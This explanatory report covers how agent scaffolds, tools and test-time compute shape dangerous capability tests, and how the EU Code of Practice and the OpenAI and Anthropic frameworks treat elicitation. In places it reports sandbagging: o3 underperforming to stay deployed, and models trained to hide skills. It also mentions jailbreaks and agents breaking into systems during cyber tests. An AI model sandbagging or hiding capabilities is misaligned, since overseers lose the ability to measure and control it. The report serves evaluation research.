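# Agent scaffolds and tools in dangerous capability tests by AI model providers

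## What is capability elicitation, and why do tools and agent loops matter?

Before a company releases a new general-purpose AI model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological or chemical weapon. Decisions about release depend partly on these dangerous capability tests. Several developers have published frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a typical threshold in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) as the ability to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help in creating and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

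Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that can only answer in text may fail a task that it completes once it can run commands, see the results and try again, so test scores depend partly on the setup testers provide. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from UK AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced models, lists common techniques: prompts that push the model to plan, tools such as a command line or internet access, several candidate answers from which the tester keeps the best, software that lets the model work in steps, and groups of model instances that criticise one another's work. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, serves the same purpose. The institute cites research that estimates the gains from elicitation match those from using five to twenty times more computation in training. Under-elicitation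 occurs when the test setup is so weak that the measured capability falls below what others could obtain from the model.

An agent scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that lets it act in a loop. It passes on instructions, runs tools, returns results and manages memory. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, for instance for longer reasoning or more attempts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to this extra computation. Neither technique requires changing the model, so people outside the company can often apply both after release.

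### Capability and propensity

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A test report that gives a score without describing the test setup is therefore incomplete.

A propensity is what a model tends to do. A locksmith, for example, has the capability to burgle houses but usually no propensity to do it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and it separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). This account depends heavily on the word "tried", and it is not obvious what that means for software. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses a working definition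 and acknowledges that it does not draw the line precisely.

A model's propensities can hide its capabilities. For example, providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses to write attack code scores zero on a test of writing it, however skilled the model is. The Frontier Model Forum points out that even people with few resources can get past this training with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) or basic fine-tuning. Testers therefore often use a helpful-only model (the Forum calls it a "low-refusal" model), which follows instructions without refusing harmful requests.

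Sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability in a test, is harder to deal with. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites tests by Apollo, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 sometimes strategically underperformed on science questions to stay deployed. The subject here is capability, so propensities like sandbagging matter only where they distort its measurement.

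### Who provides the model and who builds on it

A provider is the company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. A downstream builder is anyone who builds a product, agent or tool on someone else's model, with good or bad intent. This distinction depends on the difference between a model and a system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components. Another firm might build a customer service chatbot on GPT-5. Some builders use a model through a programming interface without having a copy of it. Others download its weights, the numbers that training produces, and can retrain it as they like.

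Most of these systems do not exist when the provider runs its tests. The provider cannot wait for them, because a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards before release is useless if the test result arrives afterwards, and nobody can recall weights that the public has already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues consider it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every way a model could fail, because its uses are so varied. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, a problem discovered only after release. This was more a failure of safeguards than an undiscovered capability, but both are hard for a provider to anticipate before release. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later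 ones.

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, gives three reasons in its elicitation guidelines for not testing a model exactly as it ships. First, someone may modify the model if its weights are open or stolen, or if an employee has access to them. Second, even if nobody can modify it, a widely used model will have many users who try different prompts and tools, and it is hard to predict the limits of what they will find. Third, an outside evaluator may worry that the company has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which active elicitation makes harder to do.

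The provider controls only some of what makes an agent safe or unsafe. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divide responsibility for agents among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and conclude that none of them can secure an agent alone. But the provider chooses what to test before any of the others has the model.

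### One agent run, step by step

Suppose a folder holds twelve files, each with one month of a small shop's sales. The agent has to add up the year's sales and save the total in a file called "answer". The tester allows eight turns, where a turn is one output from the model and the scaffold's response to it.

The scaffold first assembles a text containing the task, a description of the available tools (here only a command line), the format for calling them, and the limit. The model reads this and writes a few lines of reasoning and a command to list the files in the folder. Because the model can only produce text, the scaffold extracts the command, runs it in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), adds the output to the record so far, and passes the whole record back to the model. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats for the rest of the run.

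On the second turn the model opens the January file, and on the third it writes a short script to add up all twelve files. The script crashes, and the scaffold returns an error message pointing to the March file, where someone typed commas in place of decimal points. The model revises its plan. It checks the format of every file on turn four, rewrites the script on turn five, notices on turn six that the total is too high because the script counted refunds as sales, and corrects that on turn seven. On turn eight it prints the right total, and the scaffold stops the run because the limit is eight turns. The model never wrote the total to the "answer" file, so the scoring program finds no file and records a failure.

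The record shows that the model could do the sum and would have succeeded with one more turn. The turn limit is only one of the settings the tester controls, and METR's guidelines list many ways a run can go wrong at each stage. In the table below, tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Stage of the run | What the tester controls | How a poor setup can cause a failure |
|---|---|---|
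| The task goes in | Ordinary or helpful-only model; wording of the instructions; information about tools and limits | A bug cuts off part of the task; the model refuses; the prompt describes a tool wrongly |
| The model produces its next step | Length of reasoning; number of candidate steps; any fine-tuning beforehand | The model submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left, because nothing tells it how much remains |
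| The scaffold runs a tool | Choice of tools; internet access; permissions in the sandbox | The tool does not work, or the sandbox blocks more than the tester intended |
| The output comes back | How much of the output and of the earlier record the model sees | A summary omits something that a later step needs |
| The run ends | Limits on turns, tokens and time; number of attempts; scoring rule | The limit cuts the run short; the scoring program rejects a correct answer |

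METR asks for at least room to reason in writing, a command line whose output the model can see, and some way to manage long tasks, since a model can take in only so much text at once. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, offers the hypothesis that an agent with no loop, tool or memory cannot operate at all, that adding a few basic parts raises its success rate steeply, and that further work on the scaffold mostly improves things like safety and ease of use. The hypothesis concerns coding, so it may not carry over to a cyber attack or a laboratory protocol. If it does, leaving out a basic tool lowers the success rate far more than leaving out a sophisticated one.

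### What a success shows and what a failure shows

Completing a task shows that a model can do it in that setup, but a failure may be due to either the model or the setup, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, states more generally that tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot definitively prove that it lacks one.

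Test setups cause failures often enough to matter. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports that tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. The model is presumably responsible for some of these errors, but others come from conflicts between the model, scaffold and test environment. In one evaluation, the test's instructions called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's instructions encouraged it to return as much context as possible.

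*The Elicitation Game* provides a cleaner demonstration, because the researchers knew the skill was there. They trained models to hide it and then tried to recover it by several methods. On multiple-choice questions, prompting was enough. On a code-writing task, prompting failed on the models with the more robust kind of concealment, and only fine-tuning recovered the skill. A tester who used only prompts would have wrongly reported that those models could not write the code. The experiment shows that a test can miss a skill because of the method used, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in real tests, because ordinary models don't have deliberately hidden skills.

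The score from a dangerous capability test is a lower bound on what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that protective measures therefore have to go beyond that bound, by a margin nobody can be certain of. But a company that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs an upper bound, and Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as something that produces one. To infer an upper bound from the score, the testers must also argue that they elicited the model's capabilities at least as well as anyone who might misuse it would. The score can't settle this, because it depends on how the testers' skill and effort compare with other people's.

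Successes also need careful interpretation, because a model may have seen the solution in its training data or made a lucky guess. Even a genuine success doesn't show how much the model adds to the tools an attacker already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this as the question such tests need to answer.

A hypothetical case shows how this asymmetry can change a release decision. A provider tests its models on 50 exercises in finding flaws in practice software, and any model that solves 30 or more needs stronger safeguards before release. A new model solves 22, so it can be released without them. A tester then reads the records of the 28 failures. In nine, the run hit its turn limit while the model was still making progress, and in five, the scaffold cut off a long output just before the line the model needed. She raises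 the limit, lets the model page through long outputs, and reruns all 50 exercises so that the failed ones don't get a second chance that the others lack. The same model now solves 34, enough to require the stronger safeguards, and a downstream builder could make both changes in an afternoon.

She could have skipped the second run, because METR's guidelines also allow a tester to count a run as a success when the failure was plainly "spurious", meaning easy to fix and unrelated to the model's underlying ability. That would have given 36, two more than the model managed. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns that the result will be too high if testers wrongly treat real failures as spurious, and too low if they overlook a limitation that someone else could easily fix. Telling spurious failures from real ones takes judgement, and METR describes its own recommendations on this as "somewhat informed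 and reasoned guesses only".

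## What does the EU Code of Practice require?

METR's guidelines are voluntary. EU law also provides a basis for requiring strong test setups, although it contains very little about them.

### The AI Act and the Code

Article 55(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". These are the most advanced models, whose harmful effects could spread widely through the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and the evaluation must include attacking the model as an adversary would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. Article 55(1) does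 not mention scaffolds, reasoning budgets or which tools the model itself should have during a test.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) supplies that detail in its chapter on safety and security. Its other two chapters cover transparency and copyright. The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its chairs say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page that they drafted it on the assumption that there would be about 5 to 15 such providers.

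The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider that signs can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. However, the Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

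The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are not on the list. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practice of eight developers, including these four, with the Code's rules on elicitation.

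The legal duties are the same whether or not a provider signs the Code. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Meta therefore does not have to follow the Code's provisions on elicitation one by one, but it does have to persuade the Commission that its tests reflect the state of the art. The Commission has endorsed the Code, so its officials will probably judge providers against it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, infers from the regulator's first letters that it expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance,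 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can request information, request access to a model for its own evaluations, require a provider to reduce a risk, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million; the second figure comes from Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers when talks are not enough.

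The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In October it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during cyber tests. The letters covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions about the incidents. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists that officials were still analysing the earlier answers and that investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

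Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a sanction. The accounts from November and early December 2026 describe only requests for information. None of them mentions questions about elicitation, though the extra Article 55 questions from August may have included some.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models still in testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico responded that the Office will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they will apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. On that view, the Office would oversee the quality of a provider's tests mainly once the model goes on sale, which is also when the provider's written account of those tests is due.

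That account comes from the provider itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who object that the most demanding obligations rest on such self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to check providers' claims, for instance about evaluation results. Elicitation illustrates their concern, because the EU can't tell from a low score alone how hard the testers tried.

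### Appendix 3.2, clause by clause

The Code's main provision on elicitation, Appendix 3.2, begins with a general requirement that signatories conduct their evaluations with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation".

The Code's glossary defines both "state-of-the-art" and "model elicitation". It describes the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, which is what providers of these models accept as the best methods at a given time. A signatory therefore can't defend a weak setup by pointing out that its competitors use the same one. However, the recitals (the introductory paragraphs) allow less advanced methods where these can conclusively rule out a systemic risk.

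The Code's glossary defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities so that testers can measure the full range "that can likely be attained". The definition also covers propensities, effects and affordances (what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as use certain tools). It does not specify who must be able to attain the capability or how much money they may spend. "Likely" presumably excludes a result that nobody could repeat.

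The techniques a signatory uses must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. They need not eliminate these risks, so a signatory that has done state-of-the-art work and still missed a capability has not necessarily fallen short of this requirement.

Then come six examples of what testers can adjust:

- test-time compute;
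- rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given period and can stall an agent that makes hundreds of calls;
- scaffolding;
- tools;
- fine-tuning;
- prompt engineering, the work of finding instructions that bring out the model's best performance.

The six techniques seem to be illustrations, because the Code introduces them with "such as". Elsewhere it uses "including", which its glossary defines as marking minimum requirements. A signatory could presumably leave out fine-tuning if its other methods reached the state of the art. It would need some evidence that they did, because in *The Elicitation Game* only fine-tuning recovered the more robustly hidden coding skill.

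### The two minimums

Whatever techniques they choose, signatories must "at least" match both the context in which they expect people to use the model and the elicitation capabilities of relevant misuse actors, the people who would use the model to cause harm.

Only misuse actors "relevant to the systemic risk scenario" count. A systemic risk scenario describes how the model might lead to large-scale harm. Under Measure 2.2, the signatory writes these scenarios itself, in whatever number and detail is appropriate, which gives it considerable influence over how strong its own tests are. If the scenario features a lone amateur, the testers need only the prompts and free software an amateur could find, but if it features a well-funded criminal group, they need engineers who can build a scaffold for the purpose.

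The Code limits the provider's freedom by requiring every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For weapons and cyber attacks, the Code covers both lower barriers for malicious actors and greater impact from attacks. A scenario involving only amateurs would cover the greater impact poorly.

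Appendix 3.2 does not quantify the misuse actor's resources, although the Code does this for attackers in its provisions on protecting models from theft. There, the glossary describes an outside attacker roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The misuse actor is also a poor benchmark for loss of control, since a scenario in which a model evades its operators may not involve one. In that case, the provider has to rely on the general duty and the expected use context.

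Matching the use context means, for instance, providing equivalent scaffolding or tool access. To determine the expected context, a signatory considers two kinds of integration into AI systems. The first is any integration planned or considered for its model. The text does not specify whose plans count, so they could include a customer's as well as the provider's. The second is any integration currently used for similar models, if the signatory knows of it and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

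A "similar model" is one that the signatory assumes, based on the public or private information it has, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. It can be a competitor's model, so a signatory may have to test its own model with the kind of tools that others have built around a competitor's model.

The condition that the signatory must know of an integration could give companies a reason not to look for integrations. Other parts of the Code weaken that incentive, because signatories must gather information about each systemic risk from outside their own model, and the methods listed include market analysis. The condition about excluding similar use favours stricter testing, because a provider that sells access to anyone, or publishes its weights, will struggle to exclude many uses.

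Recital (b) is broader. In it, signatories recognise that the chapter applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, but that they should still take into account, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing resources available at inference time (test-time compute). A product that a customer has announced for next spring is foreseeable, even though Appendix 3.2 refers to integrations "currently used" for similar models.

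Recitals in EU legislation guide interpretation but do not create duties, and a provider could argue that the same is true of the Code's recitals. However, another recital calls for a "purposive" reading of every measure, one that serves the goal of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The scope of the two minimums is therefore open to dispute.

Official guidance has not settled this. The AI Act Service Desk, a European Commission help site, describes AI agents as typically AI systems that contain a general-purpose model, so the rules for systems and the rules for models both apply to them. A model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk. For the risk duties that follow, the Service Desk refers providers to several parts of the Code, including the paragraph of Appendix 3.2 with the two minimums, but does not explain how to apply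 them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage".

As of December 2026, the Service Desk's answer appears to be the closest thing to official guidance on elicitation. The chapter's chairs had urged the AI Office to keep adding guidance on how to comply. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the Office chairs, has not provided anything closer. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office discussed how data on real-world use could complement evaluations before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such data could show which scaffolds people build, but only after the model is released.

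### Time, access and money for the testers

Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give their evaluation teams the resources that elicitation needs. The teams must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. They must also have enough computation for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Signatories must provide engineering support too, partly to inspect the results and fix software bugs or refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is. The tester in the hypothetical case of the 50 exercises did this kind of work.

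The teams also need time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and methods. Signatories must normally also bring in independent external evaluators and give them adequate access, time and resources on the same terms.

The full requirements apply only to the complete risk assessment, which a signatory must carry out at least before it places the model on the market and again when certain changes occur. Under Measure 1.2, signatories also run lighter-touch evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define by time, training computation, user access or other criteria. These can be simple automated tests and need not follow Appendix 3.

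This division saves money, and no provider could spend 20 business days on every intermediate version of a model. But the light tests help decide whether a fuller assessment is necessary, so a light test with a poor scaffold may miss a gain in capability that should have led to one.

### The safety margin, the Model Report and updates

Elicitation that follows Appendix 3.2 can still miss some of a model's capabilities, and Measure 4.1 accounts for this by requiring a safety margin. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do and decide which tiers are acceptable. They must leave the margin when they compare a model with these tiers. It must reflect uncertainties including possible under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and improvements in capability after the test. The margin must be appropriate for the risk, but the Code gives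 no figure or formula for it.

The signatory then explains itself to the AI Office in a Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires the following about elicitation:

- how the testers elicited the model, and how they conducted and scored each relevant evaluation;
- how the scores compare across versions of the model, across test settings and, where possible, with human performance;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more if the Office requests them;
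- a comparison of the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model is fully elicited;
- the access and resources that the testers had;
- the provider's assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into AI systems.

The random samples are the most useful item for anyone who suspects a weak setup, because they can show why a run failed and the provider cannot pick its best runs. But with only five samples, a bug that spoils one run in ten has about a 59% chance of not appearing in any of them.

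The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the provider is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Measure 7.6 also requires signatories to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. Examples include material changes in the model's capabilities through further training, additional tools or more inference compute, material changes in how AI systems integrate the model, and advances in evaluation methods. Providers must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market if they made the change themselves, and within a "reasonable amount of time" if it came from outside. They must also update the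 reports on their most capable models every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one is due within a month.

When somebody builds a much better scaffold after release, the provider must reconsider whether its earlier test result still holds, so it does not have to foresee every scaffold at release. Reconsidering the result helps less if the model's weights are already public.

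### An invented provider

Fennick, an imaginary signatory, is about to release a model, F3. Fennick sells a coding agent that will run on F3, edit files, execute commands and search the web. It will also sell API access to F3 to anyone with a credit card. Fennick's staff know that a security firm uses a rival's model, about as capable as F3, in a product that probes clients' networks for weaknesses. That product gives the model a network scanner and a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into something like readable code. It also lets several agents share notes and work on one target for up to ten hours.

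For the cyber risk, Fennick's testers have drafted a plan to test the release version of F3 on 40 practice targets. F3 would get a command line, 30 turns and one attempt at each target.

The testers start with the expected use context. The coding agent is a planned integration, so the tests need at least its tools and its running time. The rival's model is similar to F3, and Fennick knows that the security product is already in use, so the testers also ask whether Fennick can exclude a similar use of F3. They conclude that it can't. Its terms of service forbid attacks, but a customer with permission to test a network could still build the same kind of product. Even if Fennick sold only the coding agent, a user could install a scanner through its command line.

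Providers do not need to buy or copy the product, since equivalent scaffolding and tools are enough. However, they can't see the product's code, and Appendix 3.2 doesn't specify how close their imitation has to be.

Fennick's scenario for misuse actors describes four criminals who want to break into hospital networks and have ordinary programming skills, €5,000 and two months. They could probably find a jailbreak, so the testers switch to a helpful-only version of F3. If one long run costs €20, the criminals can afford 250 runs, or 25 for each of ten hospitals, so one attempt per target is far too few for the test. Giving the model 25 attempts at each of the 40 practice targets costs Fennick €20,000, four times the criminals' budget.

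| Setting | Draft plan | Revised plan | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release version, which refuses attacks | Helpful-only version | The criminals could find a jailbreak |
| Tools | Command line | Command line, file editor, web search, network scanner, decompiler | Fennick's coding agent; the security product |
| Scaffold | One agent | Several agents that share notes | The security product |
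| Length of a run | 30 turns | Up to ten hours | The security product |
| Attempts per target | 1 | 25 | The criminals' budget |

If the scenario had involved a foreign intelligence service instead of the four criminals, Fennick would have had to match specialists who build their own scaffolds. Those specialists might also have stolen the weights, so fine-tuning would have been relevant too.

F3 breaks into 9 of the 40 targets under the draft plan and 21 under the revised plan. The model is still below Fennick's next risk tier, which starts at 24 targets and calls for stronger safeguards. Fennick now has to justify to the AI Office why a gap of three targets is an appropriate safety margin when better tools and more attempts raised the total by twelve.

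Five months after release, the security firm moves its product from the rival's model to F3 and doubles the running time to twenty hours. This is a material change in how an AI system integrates the model, and Fennick has reason to doubt its earlier result, so Fennick repeats the tests at twenty hours. If F3 now reaches 24, Fennick must put the stronger safeguards in place or restrict the model.

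## What do developers' own frameworks promise?

Appendix 3.2 gives signatories considerable freedom in how they elicit a model's capabilities, but a company can narrow that freedom by publishing more exact promises. Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares such frameworks and lists seven that cover capability elicitation: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi.

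xAI is not among the seven, although METR credits it with conditions for halting a release. As a signatory of the Code's safety chapter, it has accepted Appendix 3.2 all the same. Meta has not, but its own policy covers elicitation.

Being on METR's list means only that a company addresses the subject. OpenAI and Anthropic are both on the list, but their current frameworks address the subject very differently.

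### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI states in its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) that it intends its tests to approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". To elicit this capability, it plans to use the most capable system settings, a helpful-only model and "the best presently-available scaffolds". The effort should match the high end of what misuse actors are likely to manage, given their access to the model, so testers would fine-tune a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release.

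This resembles the Code's rule on misuse actors but is stricter in one respect. A tester who took OpenAI's wording literally would use the best scaffold on the market, even though the four criminals in the Fennick example might never find it. The wording leaves open whether "available" means available to the public or includes scaffolds that a skilled team could build. OpenAI gives the release of weights only as an example of when to fine-tune, so it may also have theft of the weights in mind.

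OpenAI's paragraph has no equivalent of the Code's other minimum, the expected use context. Under OpenAI's text, a customer's harmless product matters only if an attacker could use something similar. OpenAI does promise to assess its own agents, including those only its staff use, when they substantially extend what AI systems can do. It makes the same promise for major changes to an existing model's release conditions, such as new features or permission for customers to fine-tune it.

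OpenAI cannot rule out some of its own thresholds by testing a model that only answers in text. The company has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, a "tool-augmented" version can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In biology, one way a model can reach Critical is by completing the whole production of a dangerous agent by itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

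The effect of the elicitation paragraph depends on where OpenAI applies it. OpenAI first runs every covered model through automated tests, with warning scores set in advance. If the model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, may conclude that it has not reached a threshold and request no further work. Slower work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts, follows when the committee requests it. As with the Code's light tests, a poor scaffold in the automated tests could prevent this slower work.

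OpenAI acknowledges that better scaffolds will appear, so it treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It promises to account for this uncertainty, watch for new techniques and reassess its tests "as needed", but it sets no fixed margin for the uncertainty and no date for reassessment. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes this or to use a cautious upper estimate of the true result.

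### OpenAI's version for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of its approach to specific legal duties. It serves as the framework that California requires and as the public summary of the one that the EU Code requires. The full EU version may contain more about elicitation.

The summary promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" and repeats that a single round of elicitation gives a lower bound. It leaves out the best available scaffolds, the helpful-only model, fine-tuning and the aim of matching the high end of misuse actors' efforts. But it covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2026 document includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

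OpenAI's framework is also firmer about margins and dates. OpenAI says it will apply "appropriate safety margins", and as an example of caution, it says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is a sensible response to the asymmetry between successes and failures, because it puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. But it helps only if testers recognise how uncertain they are, and a team that doesn't know its scaffold is weak may believe it has ruled the capability out.

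OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the Model Reports on its most capable models, with exceptions that follow the Code's. It also lists events that could require an earlier update, such as a change in the model's use or its integration "into OpenAI's systems" that materially increases risk. The Code's example covers integration into AI systems in general. If an outside firm built a far stronger agent on an OpenAI model, the Code's example would plainly apply, whereas OpenAI's would apply only if the agent counted as a change in the model's "use". OpenAI could still decide that the agent requires an update, since it presents its list as examples.

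OpenAI doubts that testing before release is the right method for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four risks. It believes that monitoring after release addresses many of these risks better, and calls its approach exploratory. Elicitation matters little where a company does not plan to rely on the test.

### Anthropic's move from rules to arguments

Anthropic once had the more exact rules on elicitation of the two companies. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the testing method in the first version, from September 2023, included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. An auditor with access to the company's records could have checked whether it had used the 1% without judging how clever the testers had been.

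In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both figures with more general duties. Testers had to match the effort expected of potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. They had to repeat the full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computation with better methods) or six months' worth of improvements made after training. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. It also argued that new research can make a prescribed method obsolete, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to justify any particular buffer.

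Those objections to the numbers are fair, since a team could comply by spending 1% of its compute on a bad scaffold. The duty to match adversaries came closer to what a test needs to show, and it resembles the later misuse-actor minimum in the Code.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version (3.4, 8 July 2026) no longer contains that duty. It does not mention scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning or helpful-only models as part of testing. In the closest passage, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to focus on what a developer must be able to argue.

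Those arguments do imply some requirements for the test setup. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, while the one for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. At the second threshold, a developer should argue that even well-staffed groups would be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by stealing or modifying a model. This would be hard to argue if the testers had given the model less help than such a team could. However, Anthropic presents this as a recommendation to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following its recommendations unilaterally.

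Unusually, the threshold for automated research includes a limit on cost. One way a model can reach it is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. So an agent that needs long reasoning and many attempts still counts if it costs no more than about five times as much as the staff. Neither weapons threshold has a comparable figure for computation, and none of the policy's four thresholds is specifically about cyber attacks.

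Anthropic now relies more on disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report with evidence about each covered model's capabilities. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. Its staff look for weaknesses in the methods while drafting a Risk Report. Outside reviewers, who should know how capability tests can mislead, must examine the report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. In other cases, outside review is mostly an aim. Readers may learn more about the scaffold from a good Risk Report than from any general promise, but only after the tests are over.

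The table compares the three current documents on the points that matter most for elicitation.

| Question | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name scaffolds and tools? | Best available scaffolds; tools in some thresholds | Scaffolds as a source of uncertainty; tools in some risk tiers | No |
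| Does it name fine-tuning or helpful-only models? | Both; fine-tuning depends on access, for example if the weights will be public | No | Not for tests |
| Whose resources must the tests match? | The high end of what misuse actors are likely to manage | No general rule; tiers mention novices, small organisations and experts | No rule; thresholds mention people with basic training and a well-resourced team |
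| Does it consider systems that others may build? | Indirectly, through attackers' scaffolds and new techniques | Indirectly, as a reason why real use may reveal more capability | No |
| Does it set a margin or a date for retesting? | No figure; reassessment "as needed" | "Appropriate" margins; a decision on updates every six months | No margin; a Risk Report every three to six months |

### What the industry body recommends

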